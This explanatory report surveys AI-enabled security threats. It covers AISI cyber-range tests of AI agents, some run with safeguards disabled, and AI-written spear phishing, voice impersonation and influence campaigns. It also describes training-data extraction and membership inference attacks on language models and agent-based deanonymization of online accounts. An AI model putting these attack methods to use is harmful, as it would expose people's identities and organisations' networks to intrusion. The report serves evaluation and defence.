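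Real attacks are too few and too varied to show how fast models are improving, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the same simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack takes seven. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, and they saw no sign of a plateau.

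No model had finished either range before Mythos Preview. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, whose results it published on 1 December 2026.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
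| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three solutions to six could easily be chance. The first solutions of Cooling Tower are more informative, since every earlier model had failed to solve it. The April model also completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. People need around 20 hours to complete the whole range.

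AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the trend with a larger set of shorter tasks. AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that the model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would produce nearly threefold growth and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than either trend predicted.

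AISI can't say by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. To compare models over time, AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the newest models can do.

AISI intended Zero Energy to be much harder than the first ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its setting as a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped to review its defences. The models had to find their own route through Zero Energy because it had no planted one, unlike The Last Ones.

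The models started with access to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical fault ended the remaining GPT-6 Astra run.

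*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public versions should get less help. Open-weight models offer no such protection. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap held, by about mid-2027 anyone could download a model able to solve Zero Energy. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

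### What a simulation leaves out

Some of the differences between a range and a real network make attacks look easier than they are, and others make them look harder.

| Missing from the test | Ranges affected | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or AI that respond to an intrusion | All three | Attack looks too easy |
| Any penalty for setting off alarms | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | Attack looks too easy |
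| The work of getting into the network | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | Attack looks too easy |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials | Zero Energy | Attack looks too easy |
| Employees to deceive and forgotten old machines | Zero Energy | Attack looks too hard |
| A skilled person guiding the agent | All three | Attack looks too hard |
| Cloud services | Zero Energy | Unclear |

A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer servers that AISI had expected them to break into first.

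The lack of a response probably matters most. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but nobody to investigate a warning. D, the defenders' response time, was effectively infinite, so an attack that took 15.4 hours was quick enough to succeed. A company with staff on watch overnight would have had most of a day to notice it, or nearly two days against GPT-6 Astra.

Whether defenders would notice an agent depends on how conspicuous its activity is. The ranges provide little evidence about that, because an agent that isn't penalized for setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them. The Artex attacks were conspicuous, but Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin argues that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. A fair test would end the run when a defender caught the agent.

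The seven steps in Cooling Tower also can't represent the variety of unfamiliar controllers in real plants. This makes the range too easy, although Booz Allen's result suggests that the bias is smaller than one might expect. But ranges can also understate the danger, because they count an unfinished attack as a failure. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so an agent that never reached its goal could still interrupt a water supply.

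### Mythos and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim about these tests. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so in hours rather than the weeks one might have expected. According to SecurityWeek, Warner mentioned this only briefly and attributed it to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

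Early coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, repeated the claim but noted that no agency had publicly confirmed it. On 23 June, the Associated Press reported a more limited version from an unnamed US official. According to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*, Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. The test was therefore authorised, and no outsider had broken in.

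The official also said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official did not claim Mythos had exploited them within hours. The official's account also does not support "almost all", a claim whose only public source is Warner's secondhand remark. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

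Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has said what access the model had, and what the result means depends heavily on that access. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably began with authorised access, which a foreign spy would first have to obtain. If they also gave Mythos the source code, finding flaws within hours would be unsurprising, because the model had already found decades-old flaws in heavily tested public software.

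*Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the American research firm IANS (not the Indian news agency), takes the episode as a sign that AI can speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems, which are hard to modernise. Few outsiders have examined such software, so its flaws may have survived mainly because nobody looked for them. The firm's experts recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and improving detection while slower upgrades go ahead. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* adds that the flaws are worrying even if Mythos never exploited them.

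AISI's results are another reason to doubt that Warner's claim is literally true. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed a weakly defended range in only some of its attempts. In December, a newer OpenAI model still needed a median of 15 hours for one small hardened network that nobody was defending. A model that could break into nearly every classified system within hours, without help, would have been far ahead of anything AISI had measured. It is much more likely that Mythos quickly found flaws in systems its testers could already reach.

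## Impersonation, phishing and influence campaigns

An attacker who can talk an employee into giving access doesn't need a software flaw. Institutions depend on trust. Staff act on messages from colleagues, employers hire people they have met only on video, and citizens read news from outlets they know little about. Attacks on that trust differ in how much deception they require. A *phishing* message, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, has to fool one person once. Someone hired under a false identity has to keep deceiving the employer for months. An influence campaign has to reach thousands of people who are free to ignore it, and then change what they think. Fluent text is much of what an attacker needs for phishing, but only a small part of what an influence campaign requires.

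### Phishing

*Spear phishing*, in which the attacker writes to one person, has long worked better than mass emails but used to take much more time. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) notes that the attacker had to research the target, write in their language and know something about their computer systems. A model can do the research and the writing for every person on a list.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails on 101 volunteers. A tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent a personalized email. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for generic phishing emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and expert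 emails could still differ by 20 points. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to be explained by chance.

A larger trial by Bethany and colleagues covered about 9,000 people at a university and used emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that the model's emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals. These professionals write well, but they aren't experienced criminals.

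Some newer studies measure how people judge phishing emails instead of whether they click. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group judged three model-written emails and another judged three real phishing emails, with two harmless emails mixed into each set. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test the emails on their actual targets. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which workplace details make a phishing email believable, but its participants knew they were in a simulation. People in such a study are probably more watchful than people clearing their inbox, so their ratings don't translate into click rates.

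An attacker usually needs only one person in an office to click. If each recipient decides independently and clicks with probability p, the chance of at least one click from n emails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the trial's rates, three tailored emails give a 90% chance. Reaching the same chance takes about 18 generic emails, so many more people could report the attack. Tailoring therefore helps most when the attacker wants to stay unnoticed or when only a few people have the right access.

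Security software may still block the page or the download after someone clicks a phishing link. The Russian espionage group that ran its phishing through Claude had a way around this. Anthropic says the group mainly used *device code phishing*, which abuses a genuine sign-in method for cloud email. The victim approves the attacker's device on the provider's real website, so checking for a fake site doesn't help. The group stole mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

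### Familiar voices and names

In June 2025, an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable that The Washington Post obtained, the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts were not very sophisticated and had failed.

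Criminals have allegedly had much more success with company accountants than with foreign ministers. Kapko (2026) reports in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* that three men are accused of posing as chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to make large transfers. Accountants are probably easier targets because one convincing call can complete the theft, whereas an impostor has to keep a minister talking long enough to learn something useful, and the minister's staff can check with the State Department.

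Politicians are easy to imitate because so many recordings of them are public. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the FBI warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices to steal money and voter data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The schemes also used sham political committees and fake voter registration pages.

Models can also keep up an impersonation in writing. In one of Anthropic's cases, someone copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, whom a single careless reply could endanger. Text fraud of this kind doesn't require AI, however, and spies have long succeeded with a false name and a plausible reason to write. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that posed as officials and an Anthropic employee to get into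 the cloud accounts of American policy experts.

### Employees under false names

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities and takes the workers' wages. A worker usually can't have a company laptop sent abroad without raising suspicion, so a helper in the United States keeps it switched on at home and the worker controls it remotely. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a *laptop farm*.

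In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced a large operation against these schemes, which had affected more than 70 US companies. Prosecutors charged 14 people, and the authorities arrested two, seized about 187 devices and acted against more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) adds that the two arrested men allegedly helped North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies, including healthcare and cybersecurity firms.

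That is roughly $43,000 per company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes bring North Korea $800 million a year. At $43,000 each, that would take more than 18,000 placements a year. Either most placements bring in far more than the ones in this case, or the authorities have found only a small share of the placements, or the estimate is too high.

The wages pay for weapons, but the access that comes with the job may matter more to an employer. A fake employee starts with a working password and legitimate reasons to open internal systems, so getting in takes almost no effort.

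AI helps North Korean IT workers most when they apply for remote jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned accounts that used its models to produce tailored résumés at scale. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) cites an FBI warning about workers who swapped their faces during video interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated one cell, which relied on AI in interviews and on an American laptop farm. The schemes still need local helpers to set up the laptops, which is why raids on ordinary houses can disrupt them.

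North Korean operatives also pose as recruiters. They offer programmers a job and ask them to complete a coding test that contains malware, a method that the security company Palo Alto Networks named Contagious Interview in 2023. A candidate who runs the test on a work computer may let the attackers into their current employer's network.

### State campaigns and their audiences

Influence campaigns, unlike phishing, need people who want to read them. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution (KQED). OpenAI found at the time that its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of the campaigns it had caught.

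AI companies rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The ratings from 2026 mostly support Nimmo's view.

| Campaign | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake social media accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
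| Russian promotion of a sham institute | Social media posts pointing to largely copied research | Low 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | 4 |
| Iranian false journalists | Almost 100 articles, mostly in small outlets | 4 |
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Research by unwitting staff, plus hoaxes and fake audio | 5 |

The campaign with the most articles is rated lowest, and the better-rated ones used channels that already had an audience. Anthropic, which caught the French, Turkish and Central African operations, says most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. State media gave campaigns the widest real reach. However, Anthropic's investigators sometimes stopped a campaign before it could build an audience, so the low ratings are partly due to their intervention.

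The sham institute shows how little AI a campaign may need. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that operators used ChatGPT for social media posts and logos. The website's articles came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 sampled were copies. In June, OpenAI had found China-linked accounts attacking American data centre projects. There was no evidence of meaningful breakout in either case.

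OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes two campaigns that are harder to dismiss. In the Russian one, operatives ran a supposed Latin American think tank whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives also said they had posed as an educational authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who support Bandera.

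This earned the high rating, but AI wrote little of it. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, and in some of those reports the group took credit for events it hadn't caused. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a politician who already disliked Bandera may have said much the same without the hoax.

AI did more for the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles by seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. So writing can be a bottleneck, at least where an editor decides what gets published. Good enough text gets a propagandist into a real outlet, which provides some of the distribution but doesn't guarantee readers.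 Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions, and that one outlet, Daily Kos, had carried the campaign's posts in a section that staff don't review before publication.

A hoax can also do damage without persuading many people. During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released fake audio of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial. If such fakes become frequent, officials will spend more of a crisis correcting them, and people may doubt genuine warnings.

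Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's influence work without fundamentally changing the country's strategy. This conclusion fits the other cases fairly well.

### How well models persuade

Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot show much larger effects than these campaigns do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in total, that measured agreement with political statements before and after a conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. The difference was 2.94 percentage points, which implies that conversation shifted agreement by about 10 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

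Models can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with a model made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so attitude surveys may poorly predict what people will do. The researchers doubted that such conversations would be easy to arrange outside a paid survey.

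Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that doubt in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

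| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden version's users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of users still never saw a mention.

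The tenfold gap overstates how much weaker hidden persuasion is for the people it reaches. If people who saw no mention were unaffected, the average effect on those who did see one was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest. If it faded as in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is two and a half times the hidden effect. This comparison is rough because it combines different studies. For an election, though, the average effect across all users matters most, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

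The persuader in the experiment also controlled a chatbot people use every day, an advantage foreign states seldom have. Their fake accounts and planted articles have to compete for attention. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion. The experiments suggest that if a state could find people willing to have long conversations, it would do better with those than with thousands of articles.

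### Checks that don't depend on spotting the fake

Asking staff to recognise fakes makes less sense as the fakes improve. Under a *call-back rule*, an employee who receives an urgent request hangs up and rings the person on a number the organisation already holds. This check works however well the caller imitates the chief executive's voice, unless the attacker also controls the real phone or account.

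The rule fails when people skip it. Suppose a cloned voice fools half the staff, and one in ten of those fooled ignores the rule. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, and 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Building the check into the payment system is safer, because a large transfer then can't go out until a second person has confirmed it. To counter device code phishing, an organisation can switch off device code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it.

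Employers have a harder job, because a false employee may pass any single check. On 31 July 2026, agencies from 11 countries issued an alert about North Korean workers. According to Pindrop, which sells identity-checking tools, the alert recommends in-person interviews as a stronger check but warns that stand-ins may attend them. Later inconsistencies can be more revealing. Skadden lists laptops sent to an address that doesn't match the worker's documents, remote-control software, and reluctance to join an unplanned video call. Finance, security and personnel staff may each see only one of these signs, so they have to share what they notice. The FBI (2025) says North Korean workers commonly get in through contract work, so an agency also has to ask how its suppliers check their staff.

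There is little public evidence of how much fraud these checks prevent, because impostors who give up when asked to come to the office are harder to count than the laptops police seize.

Institutions have fewer options against influence campaigns, because a government can't make citizens call back to check a recording before they believe it. It can warn them quickly, but only if officials, election administrators and technology companies share what they see. People who spoke to DiMolfetta (2026) for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* said this cooperation was weakening in the United States before the 2026 midterms.

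## Personal data, surveillance and military targeting

Impostors are more convincing when they know where an officer lives, whom she works with and when she travels. A foreign state can use the same details to watch her, recruit her or, in a war, attack her. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that commercial AI models give adversaries access to such details. Their argument rests largely on the data that models have stored, but stronger evidence has since emerged about what models can do with data that users give them.

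### The argument from training data

ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the military work of finding people and things and deciding which to attack.

1. Developers train commercial models on personal data, which they scrape from websites or get from *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell information about people.
2. Data that companies collect for advertising is also useful to spies and armies.
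3. Nobody can reliably remove personal data from a model or stop outsiders from extracting it.
4. Anyone can use these models, so adversaries can use them for surveillance and targeting.

The best-supported claim is that ordinary personal data has military value. Israel used three AI systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, to help choose targets in Gaza. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Khlaaf says that Israel's AI targeting drew on WhatsApp metadata and Google Photos. The magazine +972 put Lavender's error rate near 10%.

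Lavender and Where's Daddy show that an army can turn personal data into target lists. But the paper says they are not foundation models, although Defense One calls them that, and they ran on data from Israel's own surveillance of the population. They are therefore weak evidence of what an adversary could get out of a commercial chatbot. On that question, the paper relies mainly on sales pitches, such as one from the defence contractor Primer for software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

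Khlaaf and colleagues say that policymakers overlooked this danger because they concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI Now Institute's *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024) says that concerns about these weapons "are not most pressing". The paper's main example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model passed that threshold in 2024, and it did not account for personal data.

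Weapons risks are worth studying early, but that doesn't justify ignoring personal data, because a threshold on computing power can't be used to detect someone feeding stolen records to a small model. People usually defend the focus on weapons by pointing to severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths, so an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention before anyone has evidence of it. Another defence is that armies had surveillance software long before foundation models.

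### What a model remembers

A model has *memorised* a passage if its parameters encode that passage, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Khlaaf and colleagues rely on two attacks that exploit this. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *Training data extraction* gets the model to reproduce text it was trained on. (Copying a whole model through its answers is a different attack.)

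A spy learns little from membership inference alone, because the spy must already have the record to test it. The method is more useful when membership itself is secret, as with a model trained only on the patients of a military clinic. Attackers can also combine membership inference with data extraction. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an earlier technique that generates a lot of text and then uses membership tests to pick out the parts likely to be training data.

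The standard extraction test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recounts that researchers have also extracted entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. But memorisation increases with the number of times a passage appears in the training data, so a soldier's home address, which may appear only once, is probably harder to extract than a famous book, which may appear many times.

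The chance that a model produces a given passage is the product of the chances it gives each token in turn:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of about 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each token has a 50% chance, the passage would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts.

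Researchers can also mistake a model's good guess for memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a published method that searches for a prompt short enough to count as proof of memorisation. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

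Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. When it had to supply ten tokens, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 ÷ 7.54) were probably good guesses.

For Llama 3.1 70B and books, the comparison could detect memorised passages that the model was extremely unlikely to generate. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ could count as memorised even though no attacker could make enough attempts to extract it. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and memorisation increases with model size, so these figures may be too low for the leading models.

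An adversary who gets a model to name a soldier's street needs another source to tell whether the model memorized the street from its training data or made it up. If that source is good enough to check the answer, the adversary may not need the model.

Storing personal data in a model is still a privacy problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, so a developer can't use extraction tests to show that a model contains none of someone's data.

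### Making a model forget

The surest way to remove a record is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers in *machine unlearning* look for cheaper ways. One early approach confines each record's influence to part of the training, so the developer has to repeat only that part to remove the record.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that unlearning can leave personal data more exposed. They cite Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), who reconstructed deleted records by comparing a model before and after the deletion. Attackers can find a patched software flaw in much the same way, by comparing two versions of the program. But the 2024 paper's title ends in "Simple Models are Vulnerable", and large language models are far from simple, so the paper is weak evidence about them.

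Every method is hard to test. A developer could train a model to stop repeating a phone number, and the model would pass an ordinary extraction test even if its parameters still encoded the number. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Preventing memorisation looks more promising. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate passages before training. Khlaaf and colleagues would go further and exclude all personal data from the training set.

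### Finding the person behind an account

A model with no personal data in its parameters could still identify a stranger by reading their posts and searching the web. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The largest test of an agent used 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person on the web.

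They also built a more controlled system in which a model extracts clues from posts, searches a fixed set of profiles for similar people, compares the best candidates and rates its confidence.

| Test | People correctly identified | Share of the system's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, Hacker News users | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
| Agent, two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
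| Agent, scientists in partly redacted interviews | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82% |
| Controlled system, Hacker News to LinkedIn | 45.1% | 99% |
| Older method without a language model, same task | 0.1% | 99% |
| Controlled system, Reddit users across film forums | 2.8% | 99% |

Most of the controlled system's success on Hacker News came from comparing candidates. Search alone identified only 4.4% of users at the same accuracy. A person could also have weighed the clues, but would have needed hours for each profile. Lermen and colleagues conclude that models threaten anonymity mainly by reducing the effort an investigation takes, not necessarily by exceeding human skill.

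The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. For the Hacker News users, that comes to $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, including the cost of failed attempts.

The 67% figure would probably be lower for people trying to hide, because these users had publicly linked their accounts to their names. The interviews are a more realistic test because the scientists had not identified themselves, but the researchers had to rely on their own judgment to decide whether the agent had found the right people. The film forum results show that some accounts reveal very little.

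### How harmless facts identify a soldier

Most facts about a person are also true of many others, but a combination of them may fit only one person. Lermen and colleagues cite an old finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

Suppose a soldier posts under a false name on a running forum. Over two years, the soldier mentions the town near the base, a job, a length of service, a home state and a race. The figures below are invented.

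| What the posts reveal | Share of soldiers it fits | Soldiers expected to fit by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Serves at the base near the town | – | 10,000 |
| Repairs helicopters | 5% | 500 |
| Has served for seven years | 10% | 50 |
| Grew up in Ohio | 4% | 2 |
| Ran a certain marathon last spring | 2% | 0.04 |

There is only about a 4% chance that anyone else at the base fits the whole description, assuming the facts are unrelated. If a group of friends from the same workshop ran the marathon together, more people would fit. A public list of race results could supply the soldier's name, even though the soldier never posted anything secret. Old posts also reveal more once they are tied to a name. For example, a complaint about cancelled leave might suggest when the unit is about to deploy.

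An intelligence service could always have identified a single soldier this way. But if it had 2,000 such accounts and an analyst needed five hours for each, the work would take 10,000 hours, a full year for the intelligence team imagined earlier. An AI agent could examine them all for $8,000, at $4 each. Even at 25%, the lowest success rate in the Reddit tests, the service would correctly identify 500 soldiers.

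Such a system would also get some names wrong, and a larger share of the names will be wrong when most of the accounts belong to other people. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to members of a particular unit. A system that finds 67 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would produce 67 correct names and 99 wrong ones. A spy looking for recruits would waste a message on each wrong name, but an army using the list to choose targets could kill a civilian. An adversary that doesn't care about civilians may use the list anyway.

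### Sorting stolen information

Hackers often steal far more information than they can read. On 16 November 2026, DiMolfetta reported that Google had found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information. Otto notes that Google's earlier reports had already described hackers using AI to summarise what they had taken. Anthropic found hackers doing the same in the espionage campaign of September 2025.

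An analyst who reads two emails a minute would need more than 8,300 hours to read a million. At the prices in the Enron experiment, a model could search them all for passwords for perhaps $200. Judging which messages matter to a foreign ministry is harder than looking for passwords. The operators of the espionage campaign also had to check Claude's findings, but checking a shortlist takes much less time than reading every email.

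Models can also build profiles from public material. According to The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups*, hacking groups including the China-linked Mustang Panda used Google's Gemini to compile dossiers on people in Pakistan and map how separatist groups were organised. Another group collected information about technical jobs and salaries at defence companies to choose targets for phishing emails. Google noted that such research can look like ordinary professional work, so an AI company can't easily block it without also blocking recruiters and journalists.

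Stolen and public data are more valuable together. Nextgov/FCW reported that a leak in October 2026 exposed the contact details and sensitive job information of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security. There is no public evidence that a foreign state has used that leak with a model, but a list connecting names to jobs would supply the information missing from the forum posts in the example.

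### Could an adversary simply buy the data?

An adversary that wants soldiers' addresses might do better to buy them from a data broker than to ask a chatbot. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought data on American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. A broker's record can be wrong or out of date, but it includes a name, and the buyer doesn't have to worry that a model made it up.

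This objection largely defeats the claim that data stored in models is an important new source for adversaries. Whittaker's comment to Defense One also counts against the claim. She said that Ukraine can't build systems like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's whole population. Commercial models were available to Ukraine but evidently didn't fill that gap.

The objection is much weaker against the analysis of data, because cheap records give a model more data to analyze. A broker may sell a soldier's address and shopping habits without knowing which forum account the soldier uses. Some brokers also sell phone location data without names, but removing the names protects people less than it seems to. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which four points in time and place were enough to pick out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. A buyer who knows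 from someone's posts where they were on four occasions could often find the full record of their movements in the data.

Data brokers sell personal records that models can then analyze. At 12 cents a record and $4 an investigation, the analysis can cost more than 30 times as much as the data, so cheaper models would reduce the larger of the two costs.

Khlaaf and colleagues note that armies plant false information and that open sources contain a lot of misinformation, which makes these sources less useful for battlefield decisions. An adversary that relies on a model to read them can also be deceived.

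### Limits on selling data, and on models

In February 2024, President Biden signed an executive order to restrict bulk transfers, including sales, of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", which include China and Russia. According to the order, such countries could use the data to build and refine AI and to support espionage, influence campaigns and attacks.

Khlaaf and colleagues object that the order did not extend to models. They argue that if an American company can't sell a rival state a database, it shouldn't be able to sell a model trained on that database, because the buyer could extract some of the records or use insights derived from them. The Justice Department's rule under the order, which took effect in April 2025, partly meets this objection. In one of its examples, a US company licenses a chatbot to customers tied to a rival state, and the chatbot can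 reproduce bulk health data from its training. The rule treats this as a prohibited transfer of data.

Their proposal would also cover models trained on restricted data even without evidence that the data could be extracted. That is reasonable for a model trained on a sensitive collection, such as medical records or the movements of phones around military bases. A developer can't prove that such a model retains none of its data, and few legitimate customers in a rival state would need it. The case is weaker for general-purpose models. Adversaries already have open-weight models, the measured extraction rates suggest that they would get few useful records, and a ban would not affect a model's ability to analyse data from elsewhere.

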